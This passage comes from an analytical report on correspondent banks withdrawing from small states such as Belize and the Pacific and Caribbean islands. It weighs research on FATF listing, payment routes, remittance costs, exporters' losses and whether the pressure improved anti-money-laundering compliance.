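Threat is low in much of the Pacific. D'Hulster and colleagues cite a 2021 index of organised crime, in which a higher score means more crime. Island states averaged 3.67, against 5.33 for other coastal states, though Papua New Guinea scored 5.4. Vulnerability scores, however, come mainly from FATF's grades for technical compliance and effectiveness, and most Pacific countries do badly on effectiveness. Assessors also tend to treat the consequences as grave whatever the amount, so $100 for terrorists counts as seriously as $1 million. High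 scores for vulnerability and consequences can outweigh a low crime rate.

In 2015 the reviewers rated Samoa's money laundering controls as having low or moderate effectiveness on ten of eleven measures, though crime that generated money within the country appeared to be low. They were mainly worried about the offshore sector. At the end of 2014 Samoa had 34,000 international business companies, which foreigners set up there under rules that keep the owners' names out of public view. The reviewers found little evidence that anyone was laundering foreign money through these companies, but they pointed out that a weak system might fail to notice it.

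That is a good reason to ask hard questions about a Samoan shell company, but a poor reason to suspect a fruit picker's transfer to her mother. New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs drew this distinction in 2021, when it rated the inherent risk of remittances to the Pacific through non-bank operators as medium overall but that of family transfers under NZ$1,000 as low. A correspondent that gives the whole country a single risk score misses this distinction and raises both C and its estimate of p for every bank there.

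The underlying risk assessment is not very exact either, even in rich countries. D'Hulster and colleagues cite a study by Ferwerda and Reuter of eleven national risk assessments from eight major economies. Most relied largely on expert opinion, which officials collected in ways the researchers considered unsound, and only one described its method.

### What the banks gave as their reasons

Banks explained in several surveys why relationships ended. The Financial Stability Board asked 43 correspondents to count the closures in which each reason had played a significant role. Together they had about 17,700 relationships in June 2015 and 1,220 fewer a year later. These figures do not include banks in the United States or Switzerland, which is a serious gap because American banks clear so many dollar payments.

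Business strategy was a factor in about 41 per cent of closures. This category includes dormant accounts (17 per cent), which a bank would close whatever the risk, because an unused account earns nothing and still needs reviewing. Compliance and reputation were a factor in about 22 per cent of closures, and the bank's general appetite for risk was a factor in about the same share.

Lack of profitability also accounted for about 22 per cent, but Rice and von Peter put the share of exits for economic reasons at about a third. They seem to have added two smaller groups. The larger, at 7 per cent, consists of accounts too small to justify the due diligence, which the Financial Stability Board had counted under compliance. Either label is defensible, because these accounts brought in too little revenue to justify checks that the law required. Banks could give several reasons for one closure, so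 the sum may also count some closures twice.

Artingstall and colleagues obtained one large British bank's records, which show a similar pattern. The bank ended 207 correspondent relationships between 2012 and October 2015. It attributed 44 of these closures, about a fifth, to financial crime risk or other compliance problems, and nearly all the rest to economics or dormancy.

The World Bank's survey of 2015 appears to contradict this, since 95 per cent of large banks cited concerns about money laundering or terrorist financing. The difference lies mostly in the question. The World Bank asked which causes had led a bank to close or restrict accounts, so a bank that closed one account in a hundred over money laundering could tick the box just like a bank that closed ninety. Its survey is more useful for comparing the two ends of the relationship:

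| Reason | Large international banks (20) | Local and regional banks (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about money laundering or terrorist financing | 95% | 19% |
| Too little confidence in the respondent's customer checks | 80% | 6% |
| FATF listing or similar designation of the country | 75% | 4% |
| Lack of profitability | 80% | 46% |

Local banks may not have known why they lost their accounts. They could report only what the correspondent had told them, and the law may forbid a correspondent to reveal that it has reported a suspicion to the authorities. Large banks also had a reason to blame the rules, because doing so helped them argue for softer ones, as Nance and Tsingou's account of their bargaining would suggest, and local banks had little reason to volunteer that their own controls were weak.

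By the end of 2019, some local banks were giving both kinds of reason. *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*, by Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, reports a survey of 91 local banks in 28 countries where the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) works. When asked for the most important reasons for the decline in correspondent relationships, 67 per cent chose a statement that the relationships did not bring in enough business to justify additional due diligence, and 51 per cent chose stricter enforcement of anti-money-laundering rules. The first statement closely matches the exit condition, although the researchers wrote it and the banks only selected it.

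Such answers cannot show how many accounts would have survived without the rules. Suppose that checks on the small respondent in the example had once cost $20,000 a year and the correspondent had expected no penalty. The account would have made $20,000. When the cost of checks rises to $80,000, the correspondent closes the account and truthfully reports that it was unprofitable, even though only the rules have changed. The surveys are better evidence that most closures were not punishments for known misconduct. In the Financial Stability Board's figures, a respondent's actual failure to comply played a part in only 4 per cent of closures.

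The pattern of withdrawals, which can be checked without relying on the banks' own explanations, supports the model only in part. Rice and von Peter found that countries with stronger growth and trade lost fewer correspondents, as expected if revenue matters, and that countries with more perceived corruption lost more. But the size of the economy made little difference in most of their tests.

The Financial Stability Board's two sets of data differ on whether small economies lost a larger share of their correspondent banks than large ones. Among the correspondents in its survey, the number serving the smallest economies fell by 29 per cent between 2011 and 2016, compared with 3 per cent for the largest. In data from SWIFT, the network that carries most banks' payment messages, the falls for the smallest and largest economies were nearly equal. The survey covered many of the largest correspondents,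 while SWIFT's count includes any bank that exchanged messages with the country, so large banks may have left small countries while smaller or regional ones stayed.

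## What small states lost when correspondent banks withdrew

When banks in poorer countries first complained about closed correspondent accounts, the worst prediction was that whole countries would be unable to pay for imported food and fuel. Testing that prediction takes some care because a country can lose several different things when a correspondent bank leaves.

Suppose Tonga's banks hold accounts at three banks in Australia and one in the United States. If one Australian bank closes its accounts for them, Tonga loses a relationship, but its banks can still deal directly with Australia. If the other two Australian banks follow, Tonga loses a route, and the fruit picker's A$390 has to go through New York. The money may arrive later and cost more to send, but the total paid to Tonga need not fall. Tonga loses all contact with the system only if the American bank also leaves and no other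 bank replaces it.

If one bank refused every customer in Tonga, the statistics would show only a loss of correspondent relationships. Tonga would also lose payment routes, and eventually payments, if most banks did the same.

### Relationships and routes

Rice and von Peter used SWIFT's records of payment messages between more than 200 countries and territories. They counted a foreign bank as one of a country's active correspondents if it exchanged messages with that country's banks. They used "corridor" to mean a route on which banks in one country send messages to banks in another.

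Between 2011 and 2018 the number of active correspondents fell by 20 per cent, and the number of direct routes between countries fell by about a tenth, from 10,800 to 9,800. Almost every country lost correspondents, with regional falls ranging from 12 per cent in North America to 30 per cent in Latin America. Even 10,800 routes was less than a quarter of the possible number, so most pairs of countries had no direct route to begin with, and sending money through a third country was already normal.

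SWIFT did not release figures on routes for individual countries, so Rice and von Peter estimated them from Bank for International Settlements (BIS) statistics on the deposits that banks hold with one another across borders. Countries lost routes about half as fast as they lost correspondents. The routes would have survived if correspondents had only reduced the number of banks they served in each country, so in many places the last correspondent on a route must have left too.

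The decline continued after 2018. According to Retail Banker International, a trade publication, the number of active correspondents fell by about 4 per cent in 2020, bringing the total fall since 2011 to about 25 per cent. *Cross-border payments* (Smets 2025), a speech by a senior BIS economist, extended the series to 2022 and reported a decline in every region, while payment volumes rose.

Small islands lost the largest share of their direct banking links. According to BIS figures given by Nance and Tsingou, between 2011 and 2019 the average number of countries that a country's banks could reach directly fell by 33 per cent in the Caribbean, 36 per cent in Polynesia (which includes Tonga and Samoa) and 41 per cent in Melanesia (which includes Fiji and Vanuatu), compared with 13 per cent in Western Europe.

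### Which countries lost the most correspondents

Although economic size made little difference in Rice and von Peter's regression, losing the same share of correspondents put small states at greater risk. A country with 200 correspondents that loses a fifth of them still has 160 to choose from, but a country with five that loses one may have no bank left that clears US dollars.

Jurisdictions that international bodies widely class as offshore centres lost 11 percentage points more of their correspondents than other jurisdictions, even after Rice and von Peter adjusted for population. Bermuda and the Channel Islands lost more than Singapore or Ireland, which fewer lists class as offshore. The effect disappeared when Rice and von Peter added measures of corruption, sanctions and weak money-laundering controls, partly because these measures explained some of the same losses and partly because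 several well-known offshore centres had no data on them and dropped out of the sample. The regression therefore cannot show whether correspondents were avoiding offshore business itself or the weak controls that sometimes come with it.

In the same article, the regression shows an extra loss of about 20 percentage points for countries that FATF repeatedly listed. The main text gives 25 points, comparing countries with a long history of deficient controls with the average. Both figures are large relative to the sample's average loss of 24 per cent.

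Banks did not withdraw from every country with a bad reputation. Years spent under American sanctions did not have the expected effect, and some long-sanctioned countries, including South Sudan, gained correspondents. A 20-point rise on an index of perceived corruption went with a further loss of only about 4 per cent. Rice and von Peter caution that their method assumes losses rise steadily with risk, so it could miss cases where banks grouped several neighbouring countries together and left them all.

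### Payments after the banks left

Nance and Tsingou think the alarm about de-risking was greatly overdone, and their main evidence is that payments grew. Between 2011 and 2019 the number of correspondent relationships worldwide fell by about a fifth, but the number of payment messages rose by 45 per cent and their total value by 22 per cent. Small island states and dependent territories lost a larger share of their relationships than any other group, yet the value of their payments rose by 25 per cent. Vanuatu lost 57.8 per cent of its foreign counterparties while the value of its payments rose by 65.4 per cent.

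In just over a third of jurisdictions, though, the value of payments fell. Cyprus and Latvia had the largest falls, of about 80 per cent, which Nance and Tsingou put down to scandals over money laundering and tax evasion. Of the 21 offshore financial centres they looked at, 20 had lost correspondent relationships, and the value of payments had risen in only 10. It fell in every Caribbean and Atlantic centre on their list (the Bahamas, Barbados, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands) and in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man.

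These falls are hard to interpret because SWIFT's totals do not separate laundered money from a legitimate company's dividend or a hotel's payment for kitchen equipment. If most of the lost value was criminal, the banks' withdrawal did what governments wanted.

The rising totals are also hard to interpret because they include transfers between banks and large companies. A single payment of A$39 million adds the same amount as 100,000 remittances the size of the fruit picker's, so a country's total could rise while its money transfer operators were losing their accounts. Rice and von Peter also point out that longer chains of banks could explain some of the growth. A payment that once crossed one border and now crosses two can produce two cross-border messages, although this would inflate the totals of places in the middle of the chain more than those of an island at the end.

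The price of sending money home is a more direct measure of what families lost, and it mostly fell. According to Nance and Tsingou, the average cost of a remittance fell from 9 per cent of the amount sent in 2011 to about 6.9 per cent in 2019. In Latin America and the Caribbean it rose from 5.9 to 6.3 per cent between 2017 and 2018, but stayed below the world average. Smets gives a world average of 6.5 per cent on a transfer of $200 in early 2025. Rice and von Peter found that prices fell less in countries that lost more correspondent banks, so the closures may have slowed a decline that cheaper technology and competition were causing.

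### How far anti-money-laundering rules were to blame

Nance and Tsingou argue that most of the withdrawal was an ordinary business decision, which they call "de-banking". Correspondent relationships were already declining before the famous fines of 2013 and 2014, and they cite the IMF's view that the pattern began with the financial crisis of 2007–08. Large banks then concentrated on their main markets and took fewer risks. New capital and liquidity requirements, which had nothing to do with money laundering, made correspondent banking less profitable. Banks had already paid for customer checks for years without withdrawing. They also withdrew from Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria, where weak controls are an unlikely reason.

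The breadth of the retreat fits a general business decision, but such a decision does not explain why countries that FATF had repeatedly listed lost so many more correspondents than others. Weak controls explain that difference better than unusually poor economic prospects do, because Rice and von Peter's regression accounts for growth and trade.

Researchers also disagree about when the decline began. The BIS series starts in 2011, so it cannot show what happened just after the financial crisis. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, read their data as showing that the number of correspondents was stable until 2013 and then fell. Their measure of how unevenly correspondents were spread across the world's routes was steady until 2014 and then rose every year, as banks left some routes and stayed on others.

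For correspondent banks, the turning point was BNP Paribas's guilty plea in June 2014. The $8.9 billion fine was a surprise, because the bank had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs and the largest earlier penalty of this kind had been HSBC's $1.9 billion in 2012. The Department of Justice also made clear that it could prosecute any transaction, anywhere in the world, that threatened the integrity of the American financial system. Correspondents raised their estimates of the likely penalty and of the cost of the checks needed to avoid it.

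Borchert and her co-authors used this surprise as a natural experiment on 17 countries in emerging Europe, from Estonia to Georgia. They split the countries into those that lost many correspondents between 2011 and mid-2016 (19 per cent on average) and those that lost few (7 per cent). For each industry and trading partner, they compared trade growth in the twelve months before and after the plea. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower in the high-loss countries, a large gap given average growth of 15 per cent before the plea. Import growth was 24 points lower.

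The trade estimates allow for changes in demand in the importing countries, shocks to particular industries and the rise of the dollar in late 2014. Leaving out trade with Russia and Ukraine, which were then in conflict, made no real difference. But the high-loss countries were not a random selection. Moldova lost 56 per cent of its correspondents, and banks in Moldova and Latvia had moved at least $20 billion of illicit money between 2010 and 2014, according to an earlier policy brief by Borchert and colleagues. A country with a banking scandal of that size may have traded less for other reasons too.

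The 2014 evidence weakens the claim that enforcement mattered little, but part of Nance and Tsingou's argument still holds. The charges against BNP Paribas concerned sanctions, so the shock came from American prosecutors rather than FATF's standards. Most plausibly, the financial crisis had already made correspondents more willing to leave, and fear of penalties then determined many of the places they left.

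### What happened to exporters

National totals can rise while particular firms lose business, so Borchert and her co-authors also followed individual exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They interviewed bank chiefs and ran an online survey to learn when local banks had lost a correspondent, and used a commercial database to find out which firms banked with them. They paired each affected exporter with one that had comparable exports, assets and productivity beforehand but whose bank had lost no correspondents. This let them attribute a later gap between the two firms to the lost correspondent.

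IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives the results of a later version of the study. Soon after a firm's main bank lost a correspondent, the firm was 5.2 percentage points less likely to export. After four years it was 19.8 points less likely, and its export revenue was 57 per cent below that of similar firms. Some firms made up part of the loss by selling more at home, but many others lost revenue, laid off staff or closed.

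When correspondent banks withdraw, exporters can lose two services. A correspondent carries the buyer's payment to the exporter's bank. It may also back a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the exporter once the goods have been shipped according to the contract. Without a letter of credit, a Bosnian furniture maker might not risk shipping to a new customer abroad.

The size of the effect depends on the method. The 2023 version compared exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with exporters in other towns, and found that the chance of exporting fell by 35 percentage points after four years, compared with 19.8 in the later estimate. In both versions the effect was negative and grew with time. *Broken Relationships*, the paper's most recent version, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues (forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*), reports the same pattern and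 finds that the losses were large enough to reduce exports of particular products from the most exposed countries.

Correspondents do not drop banks at random, and a bank that loses one may have been badly run or had weak clients. The researchers therefore checked whether affected exporters were already falling behind before the closure. In the 2023 version, one statistical method showed no difference, and another showed that the affected firms had been doing slightly better. An earlier decline is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The design measures the harm from losing a correspondent whatever the reason for the closure, so it cannot show how much of that harm is due to anti-money-laundering rules.

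In the 2019 survey by Borchert and colleagues, the share of local banks reporting that US dollars were difficult or impossible to obtain rose from 7 per cent for 2013 to 26 per cent for 2019. Banks that still had correspondent services reported that the cost of those services had risen by an average of 35 per cent between 2017 and 2019. Only 3 per cent thought falling demand from their own customers was an important reason for the withdrawal.

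The firm-level sample has no island states or offshore centres, and it includes Turkey, which has more people than all the Caribbean and Pacific islands in this report combined. Two findings still suggest small jurisdictions would be more exposed. The harm was worst for small and young firms, which found it hardest to change banks, and for firms whose bank already had few correspondents. In a country with four or five commercial banks, many firms fit both descriptions, and the bank they might move to could lose its correspondent in the same month.

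### Belize

In 2011 reviewers from the Caribbean counterpart of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) found Belize, a Central American country of fewer than 400,000 people, non-compliant or only partly compliant with 38 of 49 recommendations. Two years later the Caribbean body called on other countries to protect themselves against money laundering from Belize. The government then passed the required laws, and the body ended its special monitoring in May 2015, according to *Assessing the Impact of the De-risking on Remittances and Trade Finance* (Vasquez 2017), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank.

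Between mid-2015 and early 2016, correspondents closed over two-thirds of their accounts with Belize's domestic banks, and from 2013 to 2016 the country lost 83 per cent of its correspondent relationships. Only one of ten licensed banks, a Canadian one, lost no correspondents, according to the IMF staff paper *Belize Selected Issues* (Chow and El Khoury, 2018). By the end of March 2016, only two banks, with 27 per cent of the banking system's assets, still had full correspondent services. The IMF's *Toward a Better Understanding of Macro-Financial Linkages* described the losses as having reached "systemic proportions". Bank of America had been the only correspondent of Belize Bank, the country's largest, according to the IMF magazine *Finance & Development* (2017). Belize Bank lost its last correspondent account in April 2016.

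The central bank made foreign payments for the banks that could not, though it was losing correspondents too. Commerzbank left in 2015, and Citibank gave three months' notice in 2016, a decision Breaking Belize News (2016) linked to the closer reporting that American regulators required. Bank of America kept the central bank as a customer. Vasquez points out that the central bank may also have made itself a riskier customer by taking on the payments of banks that correspondents had dropped.

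The effects were severe for a year. One domestic bank raised its wire transfer fee from about $100 in 2015 to $300 in 2016. Importers and exporters sometimes could not complete transactions, and banks dropped customers in lines of business that correspondents considered risky. Vasquez heard reports that more business was moving into cash and a parallel currency market. Figures on costs were scarce, so he relied mainly on conversations in September 2016 with banks, traders and remittance firms. His account is therefore better evidence of what changed than of how much it changed.

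The national figures show a smaller shock than the loss of 83 per cent of relationships might suggest. Payments through correspondents fell from 260 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a little under 240 per cent in 2016. IMF (2016) expected the economy to shrink by 1.5 per cent that year, partly because of a hurricane. A United Nations study that Chow and El Khoury cite projected an average loss of 1 to 4.5 percentage points of GDP between 2017 and 2021, even in a low-stress scenario. By the end of 2017, however, every affected bank had found some replacement.

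In 2017 the value of payments rose from $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion, and the wire fee at the same domestic bank later fell to $30 or $40. But the number of large international and American correspondents fell from five in mid-2015 to two at the end of 2017, while the number of smaller banks and payment companies serving Belize rose from ten to seventeen. Two of the smaller banks handled about half of all US dollar payments, and one of these banks and a payment company together handled about 90 per cent of euro payments. Some of the new correspondents had less capital than the Belizean banks they served, and the payment companies did not have to meet the kind of capital requirements that banks do. If one of them failed or left, much of the country's trade would need another payment channel.

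The most important replacement was a British bank that acted as an intermediary between the Belizean banks and a large American one. It inspected the Belizean banks on site and vouched for their controls, so the American bank could process their payments without supervising each one itself.

Correspondents rarely gave reasons for leaving. Chow and El Khoury thought they probably left because of low volumes combined with offshore business. The offshore business was a reasonable concern. In 2018 the regulator of Belize's offshore sector licensed 236 financial firms, most with no physical presence in the country, and did not supervise them properly. The government often could not find out who owned companies registered there.

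Yet the closures also hit banks that mainly served Belizeans and, through them, importers who had no connection with offshore companies. Domestic banks later regained correspondent accounts and raised their share of the country's payments from 30 to 40 per cent, while offshore banks kept losing accounts.

### Complete loss of access

Belize always had some way to pay the outside world, as did most countries. Rice and von Peter used the BIS deposit statistics to map which countries could pay which others in 2018. The 214 countries and territories form nearly 46,000 pairs of sending and receiving countries. In at least 14 per cent of these pairs, banks in the sending country held deposits directly in the receiving one. In another 74 per cent the money could go through one other country, and in 6 per cent through two.

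Eight places could not receive payments by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. These places account for nearly all the remaining pairs. The figures cover a single year, so they cannot show whether the islands had lost their connections or never had them. The statistics also include only accounts with at least one end in the 47 countries that report to the BIS, so an island whose banks kept their money only in Fiji, for example, would appear to have no connection. But a route recorded in the deposit data may be too slow or too expensive to use.

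The data therefore support partial exclusion, with at most a handful of very small places shut out of the payment system entirely. Large correspondents withdrew, and more of them left offshore centres and repeatedly listed countries. Smaller banks and intermediaries took over much of the business, through longer chains and often at a higher price, but some firms could not switch. A World Bank study of eight emerging economies, cited by Rice and von Peter, likewise found that local banks and money transfer operators had managed with fewer and more expensive accounts, and that the effect on the wider economy was limited.

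The few figures on remittances are consistent with this. Most countries that lost correspondents received more money from migrants in 2018 than in 2012. Rice and von Peter suspect, however, that some of it moved through cash couriers and other unsupervised channels. Where that happened, families still received their money, but the authorities knew less about who was sending it.

Averages also don't show how easily partial exclusion can become complete in the smallest jurisdictions. Belize Bank lost its only correspondent in April 2016 and, according to Vasquez, still had no replacement that September.

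## Whether the pressure improved compliance

When correspondent banks withdrew, small states lost payment routes, paid higher fees and in some places lost exports. The argument for accepting this harm is that the same pressure made money laundering harder. FATF grades technical compliance (the laws) separately from effectiveness (the results), and the first can improve much faster. A parliament can copy a model law in a few weeks, but police, prosecutors and bank staff need years to learn to use it.

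### New laws in listed countries

Julia Morse, an American political scientist, has the strongest evidence that pressure changed laws. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, she tracks how many countries had a comprehensive law against financing terrorism. In 2001 fewer than ten had made financing terrorism a crime at all. About 20 had a comprehensive law in 2009. FATF began publishing its present lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had such a law.

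Morse compared the countries that FATF listed with those it did not. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed had a strong law, and none of the countries it went on to list had one. Nearly all listed countries passed such a law within five years of listing, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having one over the same period. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer to pass one than some listed countries.

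Morse also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. She is probably comparing the chance of adoption in any given month, because eight times 25 per cent would be more than 100 per cent. If a quarter of unlisted countries pass a law within five years, about 90 per cent of countries with eight times their monthly chance would do so in the same period.

This is a large effect, especially since listed countries had started behind. Governments with weak controls often have few lawyers and little money, so one would expect them to legislate more slowly than others. But besides alarming banks, listing brings an action plan that gives a finance minister precise instructions and a deadline, often with foreign experts to help draft the bill. Morse's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of that help from the effect of fear of what banks might do.

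FATF's reviews may also prompt reform without any listing. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the fact that FATF sets the order of its reviews at the start of each round, so a country's turn does not depend on its performance at the time. They found that over 85 per cent of the improvement in countries' ratings came in the three years between a review and its follow-up report, and less than 15 per cent in the seven or so years before the next review. Part of this pattern may come from how FATF grades countries. It regrades them mainly at reviews and follow-up reports, and it revises its standards between rounds, which could hide progress made in the later years. Still, nearly every country is reviewed, so some of the new laws would probably have come without a list.

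Some reforms did not last, or did not go far enough. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that FATF has listed, some more than once. Bolivia was on the list in 2011 and returned to it in 2025.

### Whether banks did the pushing

Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) attributes the new laws to international banks moving resources away from listed countries. Because there is no agreed way to measure a country's risk, banks use the list as a simple signal. Payments to a listed country then take longer and cost more. The country's own banks, which usually resist regulation, respond by asking their government for more of it.

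Morse found that countries passed the law fastest where cross-border banking was most important, as this explanation would predict. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks changed little when the country was first put on the grey list. It fell sharply after FATF threatened to move the country to a worse category, and the remittance industry lobbied for reform. Morse also reports that some banks in emerging economies adopted FATF's standards before their governments did because they feared losing their foreign connections.

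The weak point is Morse's statistical estimate of what banks did. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) reran it in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*. (Nance is also a co-author of *Blame Game*, the study that plays down de-risking.) Morse had data on 47 listed countries from 2010 to 2015, but her model dropped every observation that lacked a figure for any control variable, such as inflation or public debt. This left only 10 listed countries and 656 of 3,288 quarterly observations. In this sample, listing was associated with a fall of about 15 per cent in cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of the deposits and loans that banks receive from abroad. With all 47 countries, the fall was about 3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no effect on foreign purchases of shares and bonds.

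Adding the missing countries back meant leaving out the controls, but dropping the controls from the small sample had barely changed the result. The choice of countries therefore seems to have produced the 15 per cent fall.

Case-Ruchala and Nance do not dispute that listed countries legislated sooner, but they think governments may have acted on a belief about banks that was largely wrong. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists created a fear of financial harm, but could not give an example of it. "It's simply believed," he said. A head of compliance they interviewed described FATF's list as one of many that banks consult. Specialist firms now also sell banks information on individual customers, which is far more useful than a judgement on a whole country.

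According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), some governments have also cited the possible economic damage from greylisting to weaken domestic opposition to new laws, and businesses have used the same argument to put pressure on governments. A threat can work this way for years without any bank carrying it out, though presumably not forever.

### The cost of being listed

More recent work suggests that the fear has some basis. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was put on the grey list. They used machine learning to choose the control variables, because a researcher who picks them by hand can influence the result.

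*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, extends the method. It combines quarterly data on bank payments, capital flows and currency trading for 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed at some point. One test compares a country's flows in the quarters around its listing with the flows expected given its economy and world conditions such as American interest rates. Another looks for a sudden break when FATF publishes its decision.

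Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP in the tests with controls, and by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. For a country that produces $500 million a quarter, the first range would be a loss of $6.5 million to $13 million in each quarter around the listing. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain. Losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

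These results are closer to Case-Ruchala and Nance's than they look. When Lagarda and Verastegui allowed only for fixed differences between countries and between quarters, they also found no statistically significant fall in bank inflows. A significant fall appeared once they added controls for global financial conditions and country risk, so the evidence for a moderate penalty depends on the choice of controls. The break at publication is better evidence that listing itself has some effect, because a country's laws and economy rarely change in the same week as a FATF announcement. But quarterly data cannot isolate a single week, and some money may have moved to cash couriers or cryptocurrency, which the data do not cover.

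All these figures measure the penalty. They cannot show that a country's controls improved, and Lagarda and Verastegui say they did not test whether laundering fell.

A review has different economic effects from a listing. Fracassi and colleagues found that in the four years after a review, a country's foreign trade fell 3.7 per cent but foreign direct investment in it rose 8.1 per cent. Stricter checks may slow an importer's payments but reassure a company planning to build a factory. Countries that do well enough in their reviews to stay off the list may gain on balance.

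### What happened when researchers posed as customers

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. It is much harder to observe whether firms follow the rules, because those that break them do not disclose it.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman got round this problem by pretending to be customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), their team sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. These firms set up companies for clients, and international rules require them to ask for proof of identity because a company whose real owner nobody can trace is one of the most useful tools a launderer can have. The team varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from an ordinary consultant, while others hinted at corruption or terrorism, mentioned the rules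 or offered extra money for breaking them.

Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens were significantly more likely to follow the rules than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones. Reminding a firm of the rules made no difference, but offering it a premium to ignore them made it much less likely to ask for documents.

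FATF's first blacklist, published in 2000 and extended the next year, named 23 jurisdictions, including several small financial centres. Rich countries had faced no comparable pressure. A decade later, firms in the havens were more likely than firms in rich countries to ask for passports, which is the best evidence that outside pressure changed conduct as well as laws.

Another reason for the gap is that several havens had begun licensing these firms, which could lose their business by breaking the rules, while American states let almost anyone set up companies without checking who owned them. The experiment cannot show how much of the havens' licensing came from foreign pressure. It also tested firms that register companies, which correspondent banks do not supervise. A firm that replies carelessly to an email might still ask for a passport before completing the work.

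Banks may treat customers similarly. Nershi cites field experiments in which banks often failed to screen customers properly, with wealthy countries among the worst. A data leak from HSBC's Swiss business showed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, even though Switzerland had good laws at the time.

### Low effectiveness in the Pacific

The results look worse for small states when FATF's reviewers judge them. *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* converted each country's ratings to marks from 1 to 4, then separately averaged the 40 for technical compliance, which covers laws, and the 11 for effectiveness, which covers results. After years of reviews and foreign training, most of these countries scored lower for effectiveness than for technical compliance. No country in the comparison averaged more than 2.5 for effectiveness,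 where 2 means "moderate" and 3 means "substantial".

A country can get a low mark for effectiveness without having much dirty money. Reviewers want to see investigations, convictions and seized assets, and a country with few launderers may have little to show them. Suppose one atoll state has no laundering cases because there is no laundering, while another has none because its two investigators spend their time on burglaries. Reviewers will find it hard to tell the two apart, and a cautious reviewer will give both low marks.

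Fracassi and his co-authors found that size and wealth were the main factors behind differences in compliance. They suggest this is because much of the cost is fixed. A financial intelligence unit needs a director, an analyst and a database whether it serves ten thousand people or ten million. If so, pressure from banks can persuade a small state to try harder but cannot reduce that cost, and the state may have too few staff to come close to FATF's standard.

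The pressure seems to have had some effect beyond the ratings. Fracassi and colleagues found that detected money laundering cases rose by 31 per cent in countries that were reviewed, compared with those that were not. They found no measurable change over the next four years in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud. They point out that crime data are poor, that four years may be too short, and that better policing can raise recorded crime while reducing real crime. The rise in detected cases is therefore good evidence that police and prosecutors became more active, at least while their country was under review.

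Morse reports that terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries passed comprehensive laws, but she warns that a government worried about terrorism would be taking other measures too. She also says there are no good data on how much money is laundered, so nobody can say whether two decades of pressure have reduced the amount.

### Mottley's objection

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that FATF's list "is divorced from where international money laundering occurs" (*Statement by the Honourable Mia Amor Mottley*, 2022). Most of the laundering of sanctioned Russian money had been discovered in the United Kingdom, the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg, none of which was on the list. In her view, FATF judges countries on expensive procedures, which cost a large financial centre much less per transaction than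 a small one.

Mottley had an interest in the outcome, since Barbados was on the grey list. Investigators also find more laundering in large centres partly because more money passes through them and more people are looking. FATF grades the strength of a country's defences, which is reasonable, because a weak jurisdiction can be useful to criminals whose money ends up in London. But a bank will be misled if it reads the grey list as a ranking of where dirty money is. *Global Shell Games* supports her on this point, as it found that the countries with the most lax company-formation firms were not the ones under the most pressure.

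FATF also makes some allowance for size. According to Mottley, Antigua and Barbuda, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and the Turks and Caicos Islands stayed off the list in the latest round because their money supply was so small, though FATF could still add them. Their regional body monitored them instead. She said every Caribbean country had faced some kind of extra monitoring in that round, despite heavy spending on controls.

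She blamed the list for the loss of correspondent banks. The figures in her own appendix do not show this clearly:

| Jurisdiction | Change in foreign counterparties, 2011–2020 | On FATF's list in the latest round, according to Mottley |
|---|---|---|
| The Bahamas | −41.3% | Yes |
| Jamaica | −40.0% | Yes |
| Trinidad and Tobago | −39.1% | Yes |
| Barbados | −33.0% | Yes |
| Cayman Islands | −24.7% | Yes |
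| Bermuda | −68.4% | No |
| Belize | −50.8% | No |
| Grenada | −33.3% | No |
| St Lucia | −31.5% | No |
| Antigua | −30.2% | No |
| Aruba | −28.8% | No |
| Guyana | −20.5% | No |

The five listed jurisdictions lost an average of about 36 per cent of their counterparties and the other seven about 38 per cent, or 33 per cent without Bermuda. FATF listed Barbados and Jamaica only in February 2020 and the Cayman Islands only in 2021, so most or all of their losses came before they were listed. The comparison is inconclusive because some of the other seven had been on earlier lists and there are only twelve jurisdictions. In Rice and von Peter's larger sample, repeated listing was associated with heavier losses. Within the Caribbean, though, correspondents' decisions to leave seem to have had little to do with whether a country was on the latest list.

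### Whether reform brought the banks back

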